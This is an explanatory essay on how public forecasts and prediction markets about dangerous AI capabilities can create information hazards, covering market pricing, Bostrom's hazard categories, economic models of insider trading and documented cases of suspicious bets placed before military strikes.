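# Information hazards created by public forecasting of dangerous AI capabilities

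## Forecasts, prediction markets and information hazards

Public forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities give the probability that an AI system will gain, or that its developer will disclose, an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. They come from forecasting tournaments, in which an organiser scores participants' probabilities for accuracy, and from prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out depending on whether an event happens. Governments, companies and researchers can use these forecasts as a warning, but the same forecasts, even when accurate, may also help people who mean harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it.

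### Prices and scores

Prediction markets trade in event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission or CFTC (2026), uses the term in about this sense, though neither the statute it enforces nor its own regulations define it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a contract's price is usually read as the market's estimate of the event's probability, so a price of $0.60 means a 60% chance. Registered US exchanges have listed event contracts since the 1990s, at first on matters like insured property losses and bankruptcy counts. They added an average of five new ones a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the same report.

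This section's example is a hypothetical contract that pays $1 if a named AI developer announces, by 30 June, that one of its models has crossed the company's own threshold for biological misuse. Several leading developers publish such thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and real platforms list similar contracts. If the contract trades at $0.10, a thousand contracts cost $100 and return $1,000 if the announcement comes. A trader who buys at price p gains 1 − p if the announcement comes and loses p if it doesn't. If she believes the announcement has probability q, her expected profit per contract is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q − p. At $0.10, traders who put the chance above 10% therefore expect to gain by buying, and those who put it below 10% expect to gain by taking the other side. Their trades move the price until neither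 side wants to push it further, and if it settles at $0.10, people call that a market probability of about 10%.

A contract's price only approximates the probability of an event. Buyers and sellers quote different prices, and analysts usually take the midpoint. Traders who lock up money for a year want a return on it, so small errors can persist in contracts that resolve far in the future. Prices also move in fixed steps. The terms of Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a contract on whether a leading AI company will pause research for safety reasons, set the smallest step at one cent, so its price cannot express a one-in-a-thousand risk.

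Contracts on outright catastrophe have a worse fault. The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that the payout may be worth less if the catastrophe happens. A reader commenting on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026), an essay from the risk-forecasting group Sentinel, asked why anyone would bet real money on a position they could not live to win. Contracts on announcements and test results work better because the winners can collect their payout.

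Tournaments encourage honest forecasts differently, by scoring them against outcomes. One common rule, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the announcement a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it does not come and 0.81 if it does. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so she does worse on average if she states a probability higher or lower than the one she believes. However, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that scoring rules often reward people for keeping what they know to themselves.

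In a typical tournament, each person's forecast counts once, or nearly so, and the organiser publishes a median or an average. In a market, a confident trader can gain more influence by staking more. That is a strength if she has done better research than everyone else, but it also lets one person with a secret move a market price much further than she could move a tournament's median.

Whether the money makes markets more accurate remains uncertain. Writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus examined thousands of markets and found that heavier trading went with better accuracy only in those that ran for ninety days or more, roughly a quarter of the sample. Too few questions overlapped for a comparison between real-money markets and sites without money. (The writer now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made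 by AI, and so has some interest in finding the markets wanting.)

### Where the forecasts are

The two best-known real-money platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, are regulated differently. Kalshi is a US exchange that has been fully registered with the CFTC since 2020, according to Sports Illustrated's *The Difference Between Kalshi vs Polymarket*. Gouker (2026) reported in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* that Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026. Most of its business is sport. Polymarket runs two exchanges. Its main exchange is offshore, runs on cryptocurrency and has been off limits to Americans since 2022, when the company settled federal charges of operating an unregistered derivatives market. Americans have regularly found ways around the ban, according to Sweet (2026) in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to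 win back trust*. At the end of 2025 Polymarket opened a US exchange regulated by the CFTC, and its executives describe the two exchanges as walled off from each other.

Polymarket's main exchange may not stay closed to Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Seeks CFTC Blessing to Bring Main Exchange Back to US* (2026) described talks in the spring about letting them back on. By late October, Gouker was relaying a report that the CFTC had reopened an inquiry into Americans' access to the exchange.

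Other forecasts involve no real money. Metaculus collects and scores probabilities from volunteers. On Manifold, users write their own questions and bet play money. The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of specialists and of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 12%. The institute has since surveyed biologists and superforecasters on how AI changes the risk of a man-made epidemic.

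The questions most similar to the example contract are on these sites. On Metaculus, a group called the Risk Threshold Forecasting community writes questions about the danger levels that AI companies set for themselves. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns the company's level 4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In November 2025, the estimate from three forecasters was 16 October 2027. A companion question on OpenAI's biological and chemical levels, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), had one forecaster, who expected the "High" level in April 2026 and the "Critical" level in August 2027. The group also writes questions about hacking, such as Metaculus' *When will 80% accuracy be achieved on Cybench*, which concerns a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

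Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* once stood at 59%. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, was Anthropic's label for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Prices on such markets can be rough. In December 2025, traders on a later market about the next level up, Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would get there before the first half of 2028 and a 48% chance that it would do so before the second half. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because meeting the earlier deadline also means meeting the later one. In a busy market, a trader would have profited from the inconsistency within minutes.

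The real-money platforms list fewer contracts of this kind. In April 2026, a catalogue of Polymarket's contracts on the data site Struct showed OpenAI announcing artificial general intelligence before 2027 at 16% and a US law on AI safety before 2027 at 27%, alongside many contracts on which company would have the best model. Kalshi's AI page was also mostly about leaderboards and best models, according to a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February. Kalshi's contract on a safety pause is closer to the subject. It stood at 13% in June 2026, according to *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page on the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, which carries the contract. Another Longterm Wiki copy shows that traders had put only about $27,000 through it in the fourteen months to late February. Asterisk puts all the AI markets on the two platforms at about $25 million.

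Software produced the most detailed forecast of this kind. In November 2026, FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* gave a 78% chance that, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic would either declare that a model had crossed any of its next-tier thresholds (for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, or automated AI research) or switch on the matching safeguards. The forecast includes several paragraphs of reasoning.

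### What the forecasts are good for

Defenders of public forecasting want it to provide early warning, accountability and a basis for planning. Early warning has the best record. The Asterisk writer learned of Covid-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left them stranded. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* applies the idea to AI by analogy with hurricane forecasts, which let relief agencies prepare before the storm lands. A funder could promise $100 million for the aftermath of a billion-dollar cyberattack by AI, and release the money early if a trusted forecast of such an attack reached 5%, 50% or 75%. The funder need not believe that the attack will ever come. The essay also describes a benefit it calls common knowledge, which means that everyone sees the same number and knows that everyone else sees it.

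Prediction markets tend to follow known dangers and seldom detect new ones, because traders gather only once a story is already large. Asterisk counts 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trading, and journalists cite them in a crisis. But the weekly Covid-19 contracts that Kalshi ran in 2021 drew only about $8,000 each. One of them, on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out Yes. A biological threshold is much more obscure than a pandemic in its second year, so a contract on one would probably draw even less trading.

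Forecasts help hold people accountable because they leave a dated public record. In June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed talk of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, while prediction markets, with the bombers already on their way, gave a 58% chance of strikes that week. In AI, a developer that played down a danger while informed outsiders priced contracts on its threshold announcement at $0.70 would have to explain the discrepancy. Pundits who belittle AI progress and enthusiasts who oversell it would face the same embarrassment.

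Planning is the weakest of the three so far. The example contract might help a public-health agency decide when to buy protective equipment, or a DNA supplier decide when to tighten its checks on customers. But *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that people rarely tie AI questions to such decisions. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years, and according to its former technology chief, they have had minimal effect on institutions. The case for openness therefore rests more on what better questions with more money behind them could do than on anything AI markets have done yet. It is still a serious case, because governments have few other early signals about what AI companies are close to building, and a forecast that anyone can check is more useful to outsiders than a private briefing.

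### What counts as an information hazard

Bostrom's definition covers both information that has spread and information that might, and it does not specify how often harm follows. He set out to catalogue the ways knowledge can hurt people and did not weigh these harms against its benefits. He added that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the information is valuable.

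A probability fits the definition a little awkwardly, because nobody can check whether a single forecast of 10% is true or false. It still carries true information when it brings readers closer to the facts, perhaps because the traders behind it have studied the developer's technical reports or one of them has seen the test results. A guess by one uninformed volunteer carries almost none. Some of the Metaculus numbers above may be close to such guesses, which limits both their value and their danger.

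Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. Forecasts seldom contain such details, although the comments underneath them could. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without being given the details. Bostrom includes the mere demonstration that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, since people try harder to build what they know somebody has built.

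An attention hazard arises even if every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has to search among an enormous number of possible methods, and public concern narrows the search. Bostrom argues that if defenders talk constantly about viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives. The more accurately defenders identify their worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

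Bostrom uses the term "signalling hazard" for the risk created when words or acts reveal a hidden quality of the person or organisation behind them. This is the term most likely to mislead newcomers, who may take it to mean tipping off attackers. His example is a scholar who avoids an important topic for fear of being mistaken for one of the cranks it also attracts. Similarly, an AI company that asked a platform to take down the example contract would send a signal about itself, whatever the contract's price. A respected virologist might decline to forecast on the contract for fear of seeming alarmist, which would make the forecast worse.

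Three related problems can look like information hazards but call for different remedies. The first is the false alarm. If a baseless rumour drives the example contract to $0.60 and a government closes laboratories in response, the harm comes from false information, which Bostrom deliberately excludes from his subject. A more accurate forecast is the remedy for a false alarm, but it can make a true information hazard worse.

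A breach of secrecy, by contrast, means breaking a duty. An employee of the developer who trades on unreleased test results breaks one even if nobody notices the trade and no harm follows. An outsider who pieces together the same conclusion from published papers breaks no duty, but may still give a rival something useful.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the forecast raises the chance of the event it describes. A high price on the example contract might lead reporters and regulators to press the company into making an announcement it would otherwise have left until autumn, even if the price was not based on any knowledge. The opposite problem, which *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* calls the prevention paradox, occurs when a forecast reveals a high risk and people act to prevent the event, which leaves the forecasters looking wrong. Either problem can occur alongside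 an information hazard in the same contract.

### What a public forecast gives away

A public forecast can reveal the wording of the question, the probability, the written reasons and the order flow. An organiser can publish some of these without the others.

The wording of a forecasting question is public before anyone has made a forecast. Readers can learn from it which capability somebody considered worth worrying about and which threshold they thought mattered. The wording also has to be exact to be fair to all sides, which adds detail. Manifold's ASL-3 market, for example, defines an announcement as public messaging that "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" asserts the level.

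Such care is necessary because a developer can reach a capability without announcing it. Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* is about the capability itself, and secret internal experiments would count towards a Yes. One trader there doubted that laboratories would announce such a result. Suppose traders in the example contract think there is a 20% chance that the developer's model will cross the threshold before 30 June, and that the company would announce only half of such results in time. The contract, which depends on an announcement, is then worth 0.20 × 0.5 = $0.10. A reader who assumes that companies disclose everything promptly will take that price to mean a 10% chance of a crossing, half the traders' estimate.

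Precautionary announcements also raise the price of a contract like the example without any model having reached the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the matching CBRN level, and traders in a separate Manifold market then argued over whether the announcement resolved their question. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that, based on expected progress, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. FutureSearch judged that this did not resolve its own question because the filing named no model.

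A sudden change in a prediction market's probability can leak more information than the level of the probability. If a contract has traded at $0.10 for months and jumps to $0.40 on a day without news, the jump suggests that a trader has learned something that isn't public.

The written reasons for a forecast can reveal far more than the probability itself. FutureSearch's 78% forecast comes with text that identifies the most likely route to a Yes, lists the dates by which Anthropic has said it aims to have new monitoring in place, and explains that persistent errors of scientific judgement keep the company's latest model below its next biological and chemical threshold. All of this comes from public documents, but gathering it in one place saves hours of work for any reader, whether a legislator or someone with harmful intentions.

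Order flow is the visible sequence of trades, with their sizes, times and accounts. Tournaments have none, though they may show when people revised their forecasts. A market can show a great deal, as in Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, which is about whether a leading developer will disclose the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up). In May 2026, an automated trader bet 78 units of play money on No, moving the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. In a comment on the same page, the trader gave the size of its total position, its own estimate of 18% and its reading of a recent security incident. The trade also shows that a small bet can move a market with low depth, which is the amount of money that traders can put through before the price shifts by a given amount.

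Real-money platforms differ in how much outsiders can see. Sacra's *Polymarket versus Kalshi Access* explains that Polymarket writes every trade to a public blockchain, so anyone can reconstruct what each account did, while Kalshi keeps its records in its own databases. Public records help journalists and researchers look for insiders, but they also help rival companies do the same.

The example contract could do harm in four ways. An employee who knows the test results could buy, and the rising price would leak the results before the company was ready to disclose them. The CFTC's proposed listing rule of June 2026 lists this danger. The contract could also create moral hazard by paying people who can cause the event or choose not to prevent it. Social-media users feared this about planned contracts on flight cancellations, which Kalshi dropped in July, as Roberts (2026) reported. The example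 contract could create an attention hazard by suggesting to attackers that biological misuse is worth trying, even though it taught them no biology. Finally, it could give rival developers or hostile governments proof that a model can do this, which might persuade them to spend money on building their own.

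## How a market price gives away what insiders know

When an employee buys the example contract because of test results she has seen, other traders who notice the purchase may raise their own estimates. In the 1980s, economists worked out how this happens in share and commodity markets. With some adjustment, their models also apply to yes/no contracts. The models can be used to calculate how fast a secret gets out and how much the insider earns, and they show which traders lose money to her.

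### Each purchase as a piece of evidence

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, imagine a dealer who serves customers one at a time. He quotes an ask price, at which he will sell one contract, and a lower bid price, at which he will buy one. Some customers trade because they know more than he does about the contract's value, others trade for other reasons, and he cannot tell them apart. Competition keeps his expected profit on every trade at zero, so he sets the ask at his estimate of the contract's value given that the customer wants to buy.

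*Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) uses a version in which the asset is worth either 1 or 0, like an event contract. Suppose a share m of customers know the answer and buy if it is Yes or sell if it is No, while the rest buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, the next customer buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If the answer is No, only uninformed customers buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a purchase multiplies the odds of Yes by the ratio of these probabilities, (1 + m)/(1 − m), and a sale divides the odds by the same factor.

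The example contract starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If one customer in five is an insider, each purchase multiplies the odds by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The dealer's first ask is about $0.14 and first bid about $0.07. Five purchases in a row move the price from $0.10 through $0.14, $0.20, $0.27 and $0.36 to about $0.46, because (1/9) × 1.5⁵ gives odds of 0.84. No is still slightly more likely than Yes. Five straight purchases happen about 8% of the time if the answer is Yes and 1% of the time if it is No, but No started out nine times as likely.

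In this version, the price depends only on how far purchases outnumber sales, not on the order of the trades. If the answer is Yes and m is 0.2, that lead grows by one for every five trades on average, so it takes about 25 trades to reach five. With one insider among fifty customers, the same rise in price requires a lead of about 51, which takes about 2,500 trades. Making insiders ten times rarer therefore slows the leak roughly a hundredfold. Touzo and colleagues show that the price still reaches the truth eventually, however few the insiders, but a contract that expires on 30 June may have fewer than 2,500 trades before then.

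Insiders also earn more in total when they are rarer, because the price stays wrong for longer. Touzo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the total profit that informed traders can expect to make. If every trade in the example is for 1,000 contracts, that limit is about $1,340 when one customer in five is an insider and about $15,900 when one in fifty is.

Too many insiders can close a market. If four customers in five knew the answer, the dealer would have to ask $0.50 and bid about $0.01 for a contract that outsiders value at $0.10. Glosten and Milgrom point out that ordinary customers may refuse such prices. Trading then stops, and because trading reveals the information, the market stays shut until the insiders leave or the news comes out some other way. A contract that interests almost only a developer's own staff might therefore leak very little.

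### Hiding in a crowd

Those customers trade one contract each. A real insider can choose how much to buy, and she will hold back if a large order would give her away. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, works out how far. An asset has a value v, which the market expects to be p₀, with variance Σ₀. The insider knows v exactly and orders a quantity x. Uninformed traders between them order a random quantity u, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The market makers see only the total, x + u, and set the price at their best estimate of v given that total. With normal (bell-curve) distributions, the result is

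price = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = √Σ₀ / (2σ).

The number λ is the price impact, or how far the price moves for each contract ordered. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the depth of the market. The insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, since her own order raises the price she pays. This expected profit is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), where it equals (v − p₀)²/(4λ). On average her order pushes the price halfway to the true value, and the variance remaining after trading is Σ₀/2.

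Suppose a contract pays one cent for each point an AI model scores on a hacking test marked out of 100. The market expects a score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and uninformed orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 contracts. Then λ is $0.000005, so an order for 1,000 contracts moves the price by half a cent. An insider who knows that the score is 70 buys 20,000 contracts at an expected price of $0.60 and expects to make $2,000. With twice as much uninformed trading, she would buy 40,000 contracts and expect to make $4,000 at the uninformed traders' expense, but the price would reveal exactly as much of what she knows.

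That last result depends on the insider not minding risk and having enough money. An employee with modest savings might not double her order, and the extra trading by other people would then hide more of what she knows. When trading is continuous in Kyle's model, the insider places her orders gradually, and the price reflects all of her information by the end.

The formulas fit a test score better than an event contract. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*, proved that the formulas describe the model's only equilibrium when the value is normally distributed. They note that earlier work found a strongly nonlinear pricing rule when the value can only be yes or no, so "half the variance" is only a rough guide for the example contract.

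### A sponsor who pays for the answer

In both models the insider profits from traders who know less, and an obscure contract on a biological threshold may not attract any. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) considers the case where one person knows something and everybody else knows that they lack this information. An ordinary market cannot obtain the information because nobody will trade against that person, so Hanson proposes a sponsor who agrees to lose money.

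*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) analyses in detail the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker that always displays a current probability, which anyone may change. A user who moves the probability from p to r receives b ln(r/p) if the answer is Yes, where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. If the answer is No, she receives b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)), which is negative, and therefore a loss, if she raised the probability. A larger b makes the market deeper, meaning that a user must risk more money to move the probability by the same amount.

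An insider who knows the answer is Yes will push the price close to 1 and earn nearly b ln(1/p), which is about $23,000 when b = $10,000 and p = 0.10. She needs capital to do this, because moving the price to 0.99 means buying about 68,000 contracts for $45,000. Her profit would be about $22,900.

The sponsor pays for this leak, but the number of trades doesn't change the total. Each trader in effect settles with the one before, so the sponsor's bill depends only on where the price starts and ends. If one employee moves the price from 0.10 to 0.40 and a colleague moves it the rest of the way to 1, they earn about $13,900 and $9,200. Two insiders with the same secret therefore each have a reason to trade before the other. A sponsor who believes the starting price of 10% should expect to pay at most about $3,250, since a No outcome costs only about $1,050 even if traders become certain of it.

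The same rule pays honest researchers. Suppose an outsider studies the developer's public reports, concludes that the chance is 30% and moves the price to 0.30. The table compares her expected profit with the insider's, and with the cost of faking a leak by pushing the price to 0.40 when the answer is No. All figures assume a starting price of 0.10.

| Depth (b) | Insider who knows the answer is Yes | Researcher who believes 30% | Cost of a fake jump to 0.40 |
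|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $230 | $15 | $41 |
| $10,000 | $23,000 | $1,540 | $4,050 |
| $100,000 | $230,000 | $15,400 | $40,500 |

When a sponsor deepens the market to attract researchers, the insider's reward rises in the same proportion, so the insider earns fifteen times as much as the researcher at every depth. Insiders earn little in a shallow market, but manipulating its price is also cheap, so a price jump is weak evidence that anyone has real information.

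Some real platforms use this rule. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) lists it alongside other automated market makers and traditional order books, in which traders post their own offers. Polymarket uses an order book. An insider there wins money from the traders whose offers she accepts. A platform that paid traders to keep more offers open would raise her reward, much as a larger b does.

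### When nobody buys

The absence of trades can also reveal what insiders know. In Glosten and Milgrom's original model, a customer may look at the prices and leave without trading, and the dealer may then change his quotes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some employee will buy heavily by the end of May if the developer's model has crossed the threshold, and that nobody will buy heavily otherwise. If May ends without such a purchase, the odds that the model has crossed the threshold fall by half, and the probability drops from 10% to about 5%. A rival could take that as a sign that the developer is not close. But if the chance of a heavy purchase were only 5%, its absence would lower the probability only to about 9.5%.

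Contracts with deadlines also lose value as time runs out, which makes an unchanged price harder to interpret. If the announcement is equally likely on any day, a contract that costs $0.10 with 180 days left should cost a little under $0.02 with 30 days left. If it still trades at $0.10 then, its traders think an announcement on any given day is much more likely than they did 150 days earlier.

### Why anyone bets against an insider

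The idea that trading reveals secrets implies that sensible people should refuse to trade. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a version of this, now called the no-trade theorem. Suppose traders have already made every exchange that helps them share risks or meet their needs, none of them likes risk, and they agree on how to interpret new evidence. Some of them then receive private information. If everyone knows that a proposed trade is acceptable to all, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end, nobody can expect to gain from it, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all.

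Their example is a one-dollar bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben, who each have a partial clue about a number from 1 to 5. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, and each calculates a two-thirds chance of winning. Naive traders would accept the bet. A more careful Ann would consider when Ben would refuse. He would refuse if he knew the number was 1, because he would probably lose. So if Ann's clue had been "1 or 2", she could have inferred from his acceptance that the number was 2, which is bad for her, and she would have refused. Ben would refuse on "4 or 5" for a similar reason. Both would still accept only if the number is 3, and then the chances are even, so anyone even slightly averse to risk would turn the bet down.

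Milgrom and Stokey recognized that if informed people cannot profit from what they know, it is unclear why they would gather information or how it would get into prices.

The theorem doesn't apply to real markets because its conditions don't hold there. Glosten and Milgrom's uninformed customers trade because they have lost a job, fallen ill or need to save. A sponsor accepts a loss in return for information. Other traders disagree with each other. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, argues that people trade far more than such practical needs can explain, and gives overconfidence as one source of the rest. In his example, Alice thinks her signal is right three times in four, and Bob thinks it is right two times in three. Bob pays Alice $24 if her prediction is correct, and she pays him $60 if it is wrong, so both expect to make money. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* questions the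 theorem for a different reason, which is that people who are still learning how others behave may not share the beliefs that the proof requires.

Prediction markets seem to have plenty of such people. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) compiles 1.2 billion trade records from Polymarket's first exchange. In markets with known outcomes, contracts trading below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and returned about a quarter of a cent less. The loss is small, but it is averaged over almost 35 million trades and fits gamblers' old habit of overpaying for long shots. It is weak evidence about contracts on AI safety, which attract far fewer gamblers. The no-trade theorem probably holds best for obscure, specialised questions whose answers would be most dangerous to leak, unless a sponsor subsidises the market.

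The insider must also be willing to trade. An engineer may decide that $23,000 isn't worth risking her job or prosecution, but not everyone decides that way. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a soldier in April with trading on a classified operation.

### Telling a leak from noise

The calculation that took the example from 10% to 46% assumed that uninformed customers act independently and that the dealer knows how many insiders there are. Neither is true of a real market. Qin and Yang found that purchases on Polymarket tend to follow purchases, and sales tend to follow sales, especially at prices between 0.20 and 0.80. Five purchases in a row may come from five informed people, one person splitting up an order, or a crowd that read the same social media post. A dealer who treated them as five separate clues would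 overreact.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell purchases from sales. The tick rule, a standard method in finance, infers a purchase when the price has risen and a sale when it has fallen. When Qin and Yang checked it against Polymarket's records, it was right 49.83% of the time, no better than chance. Polymarket publishes the true direction of each trade, so careful analysts can avoid this problem there, but market operators could also hide the direction deliberately. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure (2026)* calculates what hiding it would cost the market maker on each trade.

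On Polymarket, the median monthly cross-sectional estimate of Kyle's λ is slightly positive in every category, but Qin and Yang's time-series estimates are mostly negative, as if buying pushed prices down. They suspect that the approaching deadline distorts the time-series estimates. They also found that prices were less accurate forecasts in markets with more one-sided trading, which analysts often take as a sign of informed traders. Prices were more accurate in markets with a wide gap between bid and ask, which fits Glosten and Milgrom's theory if the wide gaps come from dealers protecting themselves against traders with specialist knowledge.

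Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, tested whether recent buying by new, large or previously successful Polymarket accounts helped predict that a geopolitical event would happen within three days. The buying data added nothing useful beyond the current price. This result is consistent with leakage, because in Glosten and Milgrom's model the price reflects each trade immediately, so past trades should add no further information even in a market full of insiders.

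Nechepurenko measures how much of a contract's total price movement came before the public news. A contract that opened at $0.10, reached $0.46 by the time the news broke and then paid $1 would score 0.36/0.90, or 40%. The score cannot show whether the early movement came from one insider, several, or outsiders who guessed well.

### Whether and when

A price can accurately reflect inside information and still leave readers unsure what that information is. A contract on whether any of five developers will announce that it has crossed a capability threshold could jump to $0.90 without showing which developer the buyers had in mind. Deadlines are a more common source of confusion, because the price of a contract with a deadline combines the chance that something will happen at all with the chance that it will happen in time.

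Fan and colleagues separate the two by comparing contracts that differ only in their deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket's contract on a strike by 28 February stood at 0.20, while those for 31 March and 31 December stood at 0.63 and 0.75. So traders thought a strike that year was likely, but they gave only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that, if it happened, it would happen within the week. The day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to 0.07.

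Across 282 such sets of contracts on conflicts and diplomacy, only about an eighth of the information in prices was about timing. That estimate is uncertain because the contracts cover at most 45 separate conflicts, and the gain from timing could be zero. A day before events became public, prices were 0.50 or higher for 56% of the geopolitical events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance. Among the geopolitical events, the median price was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls but only 0.32 for military strikes. Officers and officials must have known about many of those strikes a day ahead, so prices did not fully reflect most secrets of this kind, even on a platform where some people trade on them.

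The same distinction determines which secret the example contract would leak. Suppose traders see a 40% chance that the developer will announce a crossing this year, and a one-in-four chance that any such announcement would come by 30 June. The June contract is then worth $0.10. An engineer who learns that the model has crossed, and is sure of an announcement by December but doesn't know the date, should value it at $0.25. Under Hanson's rule with b = $10,000, she can expect to earn about $920 by moving the price there. A press officer who knows that the announcement is set for 12 June can earn $23,000. On a contract with a 31 December deadline, starting at $0.40, the engineer could push the price close to $1 and make about $9,200. The June contract therefore mostly rewards people for leaking the announcement date, while the December contract pays much more for news about what the model can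 do.

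## What trading has already revealed about armies and AI companies

The best evidence that insiders' trades can reveal secrets comes from war. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the hours before the attack, six newly created Polymarket accounts bought Yes contracts on a US strike by that date, some for as little as $0.10, and together made about $1.2 million. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a paper by the law professors Mitts and Ofir, calls the operation one of the most closely guarded in recent history. One of the six accounts, Magamyman, first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and earned about $553,000.

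The price alone would not have helped an Iranian officer much, since the same contract had traded slightly higher a week earlier. The individual trades were more revealing, because several accounts with no history were suddenly betting large sums that an attack would come within hours. Anyone could see those trades on Polymarket's public blockchain, but an observer would have had only about an hour to distinguish them from ordinary gambling. No public evidence shows that Iran's forces did so.

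Mitts and Ofir, who also screened two years of Polymarket trading for suspicious patterns, acknowledge that they cannot see a trader's whole portfolio, so a winning bet may have been a hedge against a position elsewhere. They also cannot rule out coincidence without direct evidence of what a trader knew. Tension with Iran had been public for weeks, and some people were bound to bet on the right day by luck.

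The same thing had happened in January, before US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An account called Burdensome-Mix made a profit of roughly $485,000 on a stake of $38,500, and placed its largest trades hours before the public heard of the operation. The soldier whom US prosecutors charged in April is accused of trading on that operation. Israeli prosecutors have indicted a civilian and a military reservist for allegedly betting on classified wartime information. Unlike an unusual pattern of trades, these charges identify specific people and the secrets they allegedly used, though they don't prove guilt.

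### Long shots that win too often

Famous cases can mislead because nobody writes about the new accounts that bet on a strike and lose. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, counts the losers too. It covers all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defines a long shot as at least $2,500 of purchases by one account within an hour, at an average price of $0.35 or less, and finds 66,425 of them.

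If prices are about right, long shots (bets at $0.35 or less) should win no more than 35% of the time. Overall, 14% of them won, but the figure was 25% in political markets and 51.8% in markets on military action. Long shots on elections, where few people can know the result in advance, won 23.5% of the time.

As a rough estimate, if uninformed long shots on military action won as often as long shots on elections (23.5%), and informed ones always won, about 37% of the military long shots would have to be informed to produce a win rate of 51.8% (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.235 ≈ 0.518). "Informed" here includes bets by people who copied an insider, and the true share could be much lower if traders underestimated the chance of war. The collective gives an example of such an error from the 2024 US election, when prices understated Donald Trump's chances and many long shots won without any insiders.

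The bets are also not fully independent, because one event can decide many of them. Before the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites on Saturday 21 June 2025, Polymarket had separate contracts on whether a strike would come by each of several days. Traders placed 19 long shots, worth $164,292, on a strike by Saturday, by Sunday or by Monday, and the strike made all 19 win. A handful of such operations could therefore account for much of the military win rate.

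Still, the details of the June case are hard to explain by luck. The Thursday and Friday contracts, which paid No, attracted only one long-shot bet in total. Most of the 19 came in the hours before the bombs fell, although the Americans had sent decoy bombers and the timing was hard to guess from public signs. Eight accounts together made $1.8 million. Four of them sold almost nothing as the price rose, whereas traders who are merely hopeful often take a profit early.

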